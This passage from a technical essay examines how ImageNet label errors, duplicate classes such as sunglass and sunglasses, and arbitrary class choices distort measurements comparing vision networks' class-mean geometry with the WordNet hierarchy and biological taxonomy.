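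The older figures differ partly because the audits used different methods. Beyer and colleagues took suggested labels from six image models and kept the original label unchecked if all six agreed with it. Raters judged the suggestions for the remaining images, and 3,163 images ended up with no label. Northcutt and colleagues checked only images that an algorithm had flagged as doubtful, so their figure omits any error the algorithm missed. But it includes 597 images whose labels are incomplete rather than wrong, because most workers saw both the original class and the suggested one.

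Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) instead started from a model's mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, they reviewed all 676 images that a very large vision transformer seemed to get wrong in a 20,000-image subset. In 298 cases (44%), the model was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was faulty. They reviewed only images where the model and the labels disagreed, so the 44% is not an error rate for the dataset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, and found that roughly a third of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. So if a photograph labelled "husky" lies far from others with that label in a network's vector space, the label is worth checking before anyone interprets the vector.

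Luccioni and Rolnick found that error rates across animal groups ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. At least half the images were mislabeled in 16 of the 269 classes they checked. They kept the original label when the experts were evenly split, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

The best current estimate of the label error rate comes from Volkov and colleagues. Their annotators worked on groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. In 2,763 images they found exactly one ImageNet class, and it was not the original label. In another 1,387 they found several classes, none of them the original label, and in 1,886 they found no ImageNet class. The original label was therefore wrong in 6,036 images, or 12.1%.

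Volkov and colleagues also found that a third of the images show more than one class, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier audits. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had estimated the share at roughly 40% for the 625 classes it relabelled. The share depends on how small an object can be and still count. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped that requirement because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

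Corrected labels may also be wrong. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier audits and found that only 33% of the validation images had been checked more than once with the same result each time. Volkov and colleagues were still running a second round of checks when they published, though they expected only minor changes.

### Dog breeds and training images

None of these audits reports an error rate for dog breeds. Luccioni and Rolnick left out all domestic animals. Ordinary raters often can't tell similar species apart, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as an extra vote on animal images. Their relabeled data therefore probably keeps many of the original breed errors.

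Duplicate photographs provide some direct evidence that breed labels are unreliable. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation photographs that also appear in the training set under a different label, and in some cases the two labels are similar breeds. If such a photograph shows a single purebred dog, at least one label must be wrong. Researchers could calculate an error rate for the 118 breeds from the labels that Volkov and colleagues released, but that rate would also be uncertain because the annotators included dog enthusiasts but no breed experts. The rates for birds and reptiles differ, so the overall 12% may not apply to dogs.

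All the rates above are for validation images. Beyer and colleagues checked the training labels by training a classifier on nine tenths of the training images, comparing its predictions with the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had covered every image. About 90% of the labels matched the predictions. The other 10% includes the classifier's own mistakes, so it can't be read as the label error rate. The comparison also misses systematic label errors, because a classifier trained on domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" will predict that same label for other domestic ferrets.

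*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) argues that auditing the validation set is enough to find systematic problems, because the same procedure produced the training and validation sets. This is reasonable for the kinds of error, but their rates can differ between the two sets. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class consists mostly of canoes in the training set and entirely of kayaks in the validation set. The class mean for "canoe" in the same network may therefore change noticeably with the set a researcher uses.

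### How swapped photographs move class means

Suppose husky and malamute have equally many photographs, and a fraction e of each class has the other's label. Let h be the true mean of the husky vectors and m that of the malamute vectors. If the swapped photographs are typical of their breeds, the measured means are

measured husky = (1 − e)h + em

measured malamute = (1 − e)m + eh

Subtracting one from the other gives

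measured difference = (1 − 2e)(h − m)

If 10% of the photographs in each of two classes are mislabeled as the other class, the measured distance between the class means is 0.8 times the true distance. At 30% it is 0.4 times the true distance, and at 50% the two means coincide.

Real errors are often less damaging than this, because people mislabel the huskies that look like malamutes. If the mislabelled photographs of each breed lie, on average, a fraction t of the way from their own mean to the other one, the factor becomes

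1 − 2e(1 − 2t)

With 10% of labels swapped and t at one quarter, the distance shrinks only to 0.9. With t at one half it doesn't shrink, and beyond that the errors push the means apart. The factor 1 − 2e therefore works best for errors that have little to do with appearance, such as a photographer giving the wrong breed name.

Swapping labels between huskies and malamutes brings their measured means closer together but barely changes either breed's distance from a trimaran. Suppose the husky and malamute means are 2 units apart and both are 10 units from the trimaran mean. If 10% of each breed's labels are swapped, the breed means are 1.6 units apart and still almost exactly 10 from the trimaran mean. The ratio of these distances, used to measure hierarchy, falls from 0.20 to 0.16, although the network hasn't changed.

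Label errors can make features look hierarchical when they are not. In the table below, the network represents each class with a vector orthogonal to all the others, and the errors swap labels between pairs of sibling classes.

| Photographs swapped | Measured distance between siblings, as a share of the true distance | Measured cosine between siblings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.10 |
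| 10% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.72 |

Shuffling the class names on the tree doesn't show whether the similarity between siblings comes from label errors or from the network. Label errors mostly mix up classes that are close together in the real tree, so shuffling removes the similarity between siblings in either case.

The effect can be large in the weasel family. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues found that only 32% of the "polecat" validation images show polecats, while 40% show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Of the "black-footed ferret" validation images, 80% show domestic ferrets and only one shows a black-footed ferret. Even if a network gave every species a perpendicular vector, the two class means would have a cosine of about 0.67 or more, mainly because both classes contain domestic ferrets. WordNet places both classes in the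 weasel family, so a researcher could easily mistake this similarity for evidence that the network had learned the hierarchy.

If errors are spread evenly over a group of k similar classes instead of just two, distances within the group shrink by the factor

1 − ek/(k − 1)

The effect of label errors depends more on which classes they connect than on how many there are. If 12% of the labels in 118 dog breeds are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly among those breeds, the distances between breed means shrink to 0.88 of their true values. The mean of all the dogs doesn't move, because every mislabeled photograph still shows a dog. The breeds therefore look more tightly grouped than they are, while the distance between "dog" and "boat" stays the same. If the same errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, every distance would shrink by almost the same factor, and neither ratios nor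 rank correlations would change.

### Errors that hide hierarchy

Errors between distant branches have the opposite effect. Suppose the German shepherd class has a cosine of 0.30 with another breed and 0 with "muzzle", the device that stops a dog from biting. If 10% of the German shepherd photographs swap labels with 10% of the muzzle photographs, the cosine between the two class means rises to 0.22, close to the true 0.30 between the breeds. At 20% it rises to 0.47, and the German shepherd appears closer to the muzzle than to the other dog.

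Photographs of several objects can change the measured geometry even when their labels are correct. Beyer and colleagues report that 5% of the muzzle images also show a German shepherd. Kisel and colleagues point out that sea anemones and anemone fish mostly appear together. WordNet, however, places sea anemones among the invertebrates and anemone fish among the fish. The class token summarises the whole photograph, so its vector is likely to reflect both objects, and averaging over more such photographs doesn't separate them.

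Some classes that often appear in the same image are also close in WordNet. For example, 87% of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, and 78% show a keyboard. For such classes, co-occurrence will make the measured geometry match WordNet more closely than it otherwise would. Co-occurrence therefore strengthens the agreement with WordNet in some parts of the tree and weakens it in others.

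### Noisy training labels and class vectors

Errors in the training labels can change a network's class vectors, because the network is trained on those labels. Errors in the validation labels affect only the measurement, since the class vectors are fixed after training.

Suppose 10% of the training photographs of huskies have the label "malamute", and the network can't tell which ones. The loss is then lowest when it gives a typical husky a 90% probability of "husky" and 10% of "malamute". That requires a difference between the two scores of

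ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

With 30% mislabelled, the best difference is only 0.85. If nobody ever confused husky and trimaran, their scores have no such limit, and training can keep pushing them apart. Label noise between siblings should therefore leave their class vectors closer together, but not by the factor 1 − 2e. The result also depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large weights.

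A large network may eventually memorise the wrong labels and classify a mislabelled husky as a malamute, which removes the limit on the score difference. If training continues to neural collapse, the class vectors become equally far apart regardless of the label errors. Class means computed from the training photographs also move apart, because the features of each memorised photograph move towards those of its labelled class. A new husky photograph with the wrong label would still have features close to those of other huskies, so the factor 1 − 2e can apply to validation means but not to training means of the same network.

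Northcutt and colleagues found evidence that networks learn systematic label errors. On mislabelled validation images, larger networks predicted the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Since the networks had not trained on those images, they must have learned the pattern of errors from the training set.

A researcher could measure the effect of label errors on class vectors by training the same network twice, with and without the doubtful labels. Beyer and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, removing the training images whose labels disagreed with their classifier for the second version. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.4% after 90 epochs and from 75.9% to 77.4% after 900, so noise did more harm in long training. They compared accuracy, not the arrangement of the class vectors. Their filter would also complicate a comparison of the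 vectors, because it removes correctly labelled photographs that look like another class as well as mislabelled ones.

Label errors can't have shaped the vectors of self-supervised models such as DINOv2, but they still distort any class means computed from those vectors.

### The sampling error of 50 photographs

Even with perfect labels, a mean of 50 photographs is only an estimate. Let σ be the typical distance (root mean square) between a photograph's vector and its class's true mean, and n the number of photographs. The estimated mean is then typically σ/√n from the true one, which is 0.14σ for 50 photographs. When a researcher compares two classes, both errors contribute:

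expected squared distance = true squared distance + 2σ²/n

Two classes with identical true means would therefore appear about 0.2σ apart. If two similar terriers are really 0.4σ apart, the measured distance is typically about 0.45σ, or 12% too large. For a dog and a boat 1.5σ apart, it is only about 1% too large. Sampling error makes siblings look less alike, which partly offsets the effect of swapped labels.

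With 1,300 training photographs per class, sampling error would make two identical classes appear only 0.04σ apart. But more photographs don't remove label errors. If 10% of the labels are swapped between two classes, the measured distance between them shrinks to 0.8 of its true value, however many photographs are used. A researcher therefore has to choose between 50 photographs per class that people have checked and many more that nobody has checked.

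Splitting the photographs of each class in half removes the upward bias. Let a₁ and b₁ be the means of two classes from one half of the photographs, and a₂ and b₂ the means from the other half. Then

(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

equals the true squared distance on average, because the sampling errors of the two halves are independent. The two halves contain the same kinds of label error, however, so close agreement between them doesn't mean that the labels are right.

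### Repeating a test on cleaned labels

The simplest check is to compute the class means from the same network twice, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. Wrong labels had exaggerated the hierarchy if the correction moves sibling classes apart relative to other classes, and had hidden some of it if the correction improves agreement with WordNet.

The cleaned set is smaller, and this alone would change the distances. Volkov and colleagues found 28,685 images that show exactly one ImageNet class and already have the right label. That is about 29 per class on average, and the smaller samples raise the apparent distance between identical classes from 0.20σ to 0.26σ. For a fair comparison, the researcher would randomly delete as many images from each class as the cleaning removed, keep the original labels on the rest, and compare that set with the cleaned one. Classes such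 as "black-footed ferret" have too few correct images for a useful mean, so the researcher has to drop them from both sets.

Volkov and colleagues also provide 38,628 crops that each contain one annotated object, with no overlap with the others. Researchers can use these to keep many of the photographs with several objects. But cropping changes the network's input, and the models they tested were about 10 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the crops than on whole photographs. Means from crops should therefore be compared only with means from other crops.

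Corrected labels may favour the model under study. In the main round of relabelling, annotators saw the 20 classes that OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, ranked most likely. If those suggestions influenced close decisions, the class means computed from the corrected labels would match CLIP's own arrangement of the classes slightly too well. Repeating the test with a different set of corrected labels, or with only the classes that wildlife experts checked, would show whether the result depends on this bias.

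The corrected labels can also provide a baseline that shuffled trees don't. A researcher can count how often photographs of each class are labeled as each other class, then mix 1,000 perpendicular vectors, one per class, in those proportions. Any agreement between the mixed vectors and WordNet comes from the label errors alone. A network's class means are evidence of learned hierarchy only to the extent that they agree with WordNet more closely than the mixed vectors do.

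## Duplicate, ambiguous and arbitrary classes

Some ImageNet-1k classes show the same objects as others, some overlap, and the choice of the 1,000 classes affects the measurements. These problems would remain even if every label were corrected. For example, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, but the photographs in both show sunglasses. A network is right to give the two classes the same mean feature vector, but this counts as an error in a comparison with WordNet.

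### Five confusing pairs

The table lists five pairs of classes with similar names or meanings. A "good model" here is one whose class means reflect what the photographs show.

| Pair | In WordNet | Class means in a good model | Result of a WordNet test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglass and sunglasses | A lens for lighting fires; dark glasses | Almost identical | Wrongly marked down |
| Maillot and maillot | Tights for dancers; a one-piece swimsuit | Almost identical, if both show swimsuits | Wrongly marked down |
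| Laptop and notebook | Two kinds of portable computer | Almost identical | Rewarded, but for the wrong reason |
| Crane and crane | A bird; a machine | Far apart | Rightly rewarded |
| Cardigan and Cardigan | A garment; a corgi | Far apart | Rightly rewarded |

Kisel and colleagues explain that the fire-lighting meaning of "sunglass" was lost when the ImageNet team collected photographs. Relabelling can't restore it, because the class would have hardly any photographs left. In the tree, "sunglass" is still a kind of lens. If the smallest category containing both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" had 128 members, the two classes would be 7 bits apart by information distance, slightly more than two dog breeds whose smallest shared category is "dog".

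The two maillots also share a name, so the workers who checked the photographs could easily mix them up. Volkov and colleagues treat swimsuit and maillot as near-synonyms when they relabel images. *BREEDS* puts one of the maillots under "footwear", next to clogs and running shoes, presumably because tights count as hosiery.

Laptop and notebook have the opposite effect on a test, because they are close together in WordNet. A network that cannot tell them apart matches the tree well, but this shows only that the photographs are alike, not that the network has learned a category above the two classes.

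The two classes are not perfect duplicates, however. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training photographs. It labeled 35.8% of the laptops "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook", and it labeled 17.2% of the notebooks "laptop" and 65.8% "notebook". Among the photographs it assigned to either class, it was right for 45% of laptops and 79% of notebooks, an average of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The image searches for the two words may have returned slightly different computers, so a small distance between the class means is not necessarily a mistake.

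### Using duplicates to calibrate a test

Duplicate classes can also be useful, because they are among the few pairs whose true distance is known. If two classes contain the same kinds of photograph in equal numbers, the training loss is lowest when the network gives both the same probability for every image. The difference between their scores,

(w(sunglass) − w(sunglasses)) · y + constant,

must then be zero for every image vector y. The two class vectors can differ only along directions in which the images do not vary.

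A network that memorises its training labels will push the class vectors for sunglass and sunglasses apart. To measure this, a researcher can divide the distance between those two vectors by the distance between the vectors for sunglass and trimaran. A ratio near 0 means the vectors reflect the similarity of the photographs, while a ratio near 1 means the classifier has approached neural collapse.

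Class means from the validation photographs should stay close together in both cases. Any distance between them beyond the sampling error of 50 photographs per class must come from differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. Distances of that size between other classes are too small to interpret.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* offers a way to find more such pairs. For each of 10,000 validation images, the researchers asked nine paid workers whether particular labels applied, showing them one label at a time as the ImageNet team had. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted another label at least as often as the original. For some pairs of classes, they regularly accepted both labels for photographs of either class.

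Image classifiers could still separate some of those pairs well. The researchers suggest that the original searches had returned different photographs for the two classes, so the labels were right even though the workers could not have checked them. For other pairs, no classifier did much better than chance. Since models of very different quality all failed, the classes themselves probably overlap. Rifle and assault rifle, for example, have very similar meanings.

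### One word for two things

If a classifier is trained without the class names, the shared names can't cause it to confuse the two "crane" classes or the two "cardigan" classes. The crane that is a bird should lie near other birds, the Cardigan corgi near the Pembroke, and the cardigan garment near the sweatshirt.

The risk is greater with CLIP and similar models, where researchers often use the text vector of a class's name as its class vector. If the text is just "crane", both crane classes get the same vector. If the text encoder ignores capital letters, so do the two cardigan classes, a dog and a garment. In a test against WordNet, the model then appears to represent the dog and the garment identically, although its image encoder may separate them perfectly.

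A class name can be misleading even when no other class shares it. In ImageNet-1k, "sorrel" means a horse of a certain colour, but the word more commonly means a plant. OpenCLIP recognised none of the validation photographs of this class with WordNet's name and 98% with OpenAI's revised name, "common sorrel horse". Recognition of two of the coonhounds, the bluetick and the redbone, rose from 0% to 78% when "Coonhound" was added to their names. Kisel and colleagues, who made this comparison, found further improvements by trial and error. A study of text vectors should therefore report the exact names it used and repeat the measurement with another set of names.

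Researchers can make a similar mistake in their own code if they look up classes by the first name listed for each, which merges the two crane classes and the two maillot classes. Using WordNet IDs avoids this.

### Overlaps that are not duplicates

The competition's rule that no class may be an ancestor of another holds in WordNet, but some photographs still fit both a class and a more general one. Elephants in both elephant classes can also be "tusker", and every bathtub is a tub. Volkov and colleagues add that every agaric is a mushroom. In each case a photograph of the more specific thing correctly belongs to both classes, so their class means should be close together, regardless of their distance in the tree.

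Other classes overlap only partly. Some wall clocks are analog clocks, and some cardigans are made of wool, which is also a class. "Tiger cat" means a cat with a striped coat and "tabby" means one with a mottled coat, but many dictionaries define "tabby" to include striped cats. OpenCLIP labelled 57% of the training photographs in the "tiger cat" class as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues take the 24% as an estimate of the share that show tigers. Correcting the labels would remove the tigers, but the class would still overlap with "tabby".

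Some classes can't be recognised from the object alone. Volkov and colleagues compare two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, a beach and a bikini suggest sunscreen. In the other, a festival suggests body paint. Either guess could be wrong, and a network has to use the same clues as a person. It could reasonably place sunscreen near bikini in feature space, although one is a substance and the other a garment.

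Kisel and colleagues searched for such problems by clustering classes on which EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional classifier, had high error rates, and then sorting the clusters by hand. They found 151 problem classes in 48 groups, including near-synonyms, classes that contain others, objects that are parts of other objects, and things that usually appear together. OpenCLIP was right on 73.5% of the validation images in these classes and 86.6% in the rest. Part of that gap is expected, because the search began with classes that another model often misclassified.

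Luccioni and Rolnick, with the help of ecologists, judged that 11.5% of the 269 wild animal classes (about 31) were not clearly defined and that 11.9% (about 32) overlapped with other classes.

The 151 problem classes appear in 139,524 pairs, 28% of all pairs in the table of distances. Most of these distances are probably still reasonable, since a laptop is equally far from a husky under either name. But the sunglass class is in the wrong position in the tree, which affects all 999 of its pairs. Volkov and colleagues handle such cases by rewriting the definition to fit the pictures. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as the spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all the photographs show corn. A researcher could instead move each drifted class to the synset that its photographs show, and then check whether the result also holds without the 151 classes.

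### What the choice of classes changes

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* sorts the 1,000 classes into 11 groups. Five of these cover the 398 animal classes: 130 dogs and their relatives, 88 other mammals, 59 birds, 60 reptiles, fish and amphibians, and 61 invertebrates. The largest of the other groups is "devices", with 172 classes. There is no group for people. They appear in many of the photographs but have only a few classes, such as scuba diver. A network may well have a strong feature for "person", but the tree has almost no classes to compare it with.

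Kisel and colleagues question whether so many dog breeds represent human experience or that of dog owners. They also ask why there is a class for the iPod instead of music players in general. For a study of geometry, whether the selection changes the measured angles matters more than whether it is representative.

It does if the researcher uses the mean of all classes as the origin, as is common. Suppose a fraction p of the classes are animals. Let D be the distance between the average animal and the average non-animal, and let each class also have its own component of length r, at right angles to everything else. The network then treats animals and non-animals in exactly the same way. After subtracting the overall mean, however,

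cosine between two animals = (1 − p)²D² / ((1 − p)²D² + r²)

cosine between two non-animals = p²D² / (p²D² + r²)

With p = 0.398 and D = r, the cosines are 0.27 for animals and 0.14 for non-animals. Animals look twice as similar to each other as non-animals do only because they are the smaller group and therefore lie further from the overall mean. If the organisers had added 90 artefacts in 2012 instead of 90 dog breeds, p would be 0.308, and the cosines would be 0.32 and 0.09. Straight-line distances stay the same in all these cases, so they are safer for comparing branches of the tree.

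The choice of photographs can be arbitrary too. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The labels are all correct, but the class mean mostly represents one building.

### Why BREEDS has its own tree

*BREEDS* tests whether a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds can recognise others. The researchers needed categories whose members share something visible, but found that WordNet often doesn't provide them. For example, WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs under "covering" because of their function. Its "commodity" category includes microwaves, abayas and waffle irons, and shares 49 ImageNet-1k classes with "covering".

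They therefore removed categories that were based on function. They also corrected for the tree's uneven depth and for nodes with multiple parents. When Volkov and colleagues used WordNet to divide the classes among their annotators, many of the groups similarly made little sense, and the team had to revise them by hand.

To check the new tree, *BREEDS* showed paid workers 20 photographs from each of two unnamed categories and asked them to sort 12 new ones. The workers did consistently better with the rebuilt categories than with ones that other researchers had derived directly from WordNet. This is good evidence that many WordNet categories are hard to recognize in photographs. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from grouping by appearance, since the two sets of categories also differed in number and breadth.

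When the test photographs came from new subclasses, convolutional networks' accuracy usually fell by more than 30%, while people's fell only slightly. The comparison isn't quite even, because people chose between two categories and the networks among 13 or more. Still, it suggests that the networks had partly learned a list of breeds instead of a general idea of a dog. Retraining only the final layer on the new subclasses recovered some of the loss, so the earlier layers had some of the necessary features but not all.

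Duplicate classes make this test easier than it should be. In one version, the networks learn "digital computer" from laptops and desktop computers and are then tested on notebooks and hand-held computers. Notebooks duplicate laptops, so half of the test classes are not new. In another version, "corn" is a training class and its duplicate, "ear", is a test class.

Rebuilding the tree by appearance also changes what the comparison tests. If a network agrees better with the rebuilt tree than with WordNet, this shows that the network groups things that look alike, but no longer that visual learning recovers relations between word meanings. Researchers at least have to finish editing the tree before they measure the network, or they may end up fitting the tree to the result.

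### What a mismatch can mean

When a network's features don't match the WordNet hierarchy, the network may have failed to learn something visible, or the hierarchy may be wrong about the photographs, as with the sunglass. Both can also be right, because things with related meanings, such as umbrellas and roofs, can look different.

Deselaers and Ferrari examined this last possibility in 2011 by measuring visual similarity across ImageNet with hand-designed image features. Categories that were closer in meaning also tended to look more alike, and broader categories varied more in appearance. A positive correlation between similarity in a network's features and similarity in WordNet is therefore unsurprising. But these findings are averages, so they don't justify treating every exception as an error.

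Human judgements can help decide between the explanations. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues had people pick the odd one out of three images. Each set of images tested a broad distinction, a fine distinction within a category, or the boundary between two classes. Vision models did not match human judgements at every level. The researchers then trained a model to imitate people's choices and used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people and did better on several standard tasks.

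This supports the view that the networks are partly at fault, because making them more human-like also improved them in other ways. But people who compare an umbrella with a roof know what both are for, so their choices reflect meaning as well as appearance. The sorting task in *BREEDS* hides the category names, so it comes closer to measuring what is visible. If people also fail to sort the photographs into WordNet's categories, there is little reason to think the network is at fault.

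However, ordinary people are a poor standard for fine distinctions. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* compared ResNet-50's confusions with those of paid workers. The workers confused classes within a group more often than the network did, especially dog breeds. Confusions between groups were similar for both, and were most common where objects from the two groups often appear together in photographs. So a network that confuses classes from distant branches of WordNet may just be labeling the other object in the picture.

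### Biological taxonomy as a yardstick

For animals, a researcher can replace WordNet with biological taxonomy, which is based on descent rather than word meanings. Volkov and colleagues used iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs and classifications of wild species, to identify difficult animals. They recommend such sources as a reference for fine-grained classes. A researcher could also use the photographs to compute class means that do not depend on ImageNet's image searches.

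Taxonomy can separate explanations for a network's grouping of classes that WordNet does not distinguish. WordNet's "aquatic bird" includes the albatross, the goose, the crane and the white stork, which share a habitat more than a lineage. If a network groups them because its training photographs show water, its grouping will match WordNet but not taxonomy. The crane, the white stork and the limpkin allow a closer comparison, because the crane and the stork are both tall, long-legged birds but the crane is more closely related to the limpkin.

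Such a test covers only a small part of ImageNet-1k. Of the 602 classes that aren't animals, it includes only the few plants and fungi. The 118 domestic dogs are all one species, so taxonomy puts them at distance zero from each other. The other 280 animal classes form 39,060 pairs, or 7.8% of all class pairs. Some of these classes don't correspond to distinct species either. A cock and a hen differ only in sex, and "weasel" can mean one species or, in American usage, the whole family to which minks, polecats and ferrets belong.

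Species can also look alike without being closely related. The Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder evolved similar bodies separately, and people who aren't experts can hardly tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues corrected one photograph's label from horned viper to sidewinder only after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The sidewinder is a rattlesnake, so taxonomy places it closer to the diamondback than to the horned viper. A network that places it closer to the horned viper represents their visual resemblance correctly. Polecats and domestic ferrets pose a different problem because they can interbreed and even experts may fail to distinguish them.

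Taxonomic ranks are no better than WordNet's levels as units of distance, because a family of beetles and a family of mammals may differ in age and diversity. The estimated time since two species last shared an ancestor gives a more uniform scale, but as the sidewinder shows, it can have little to do with how the species look in photographs.
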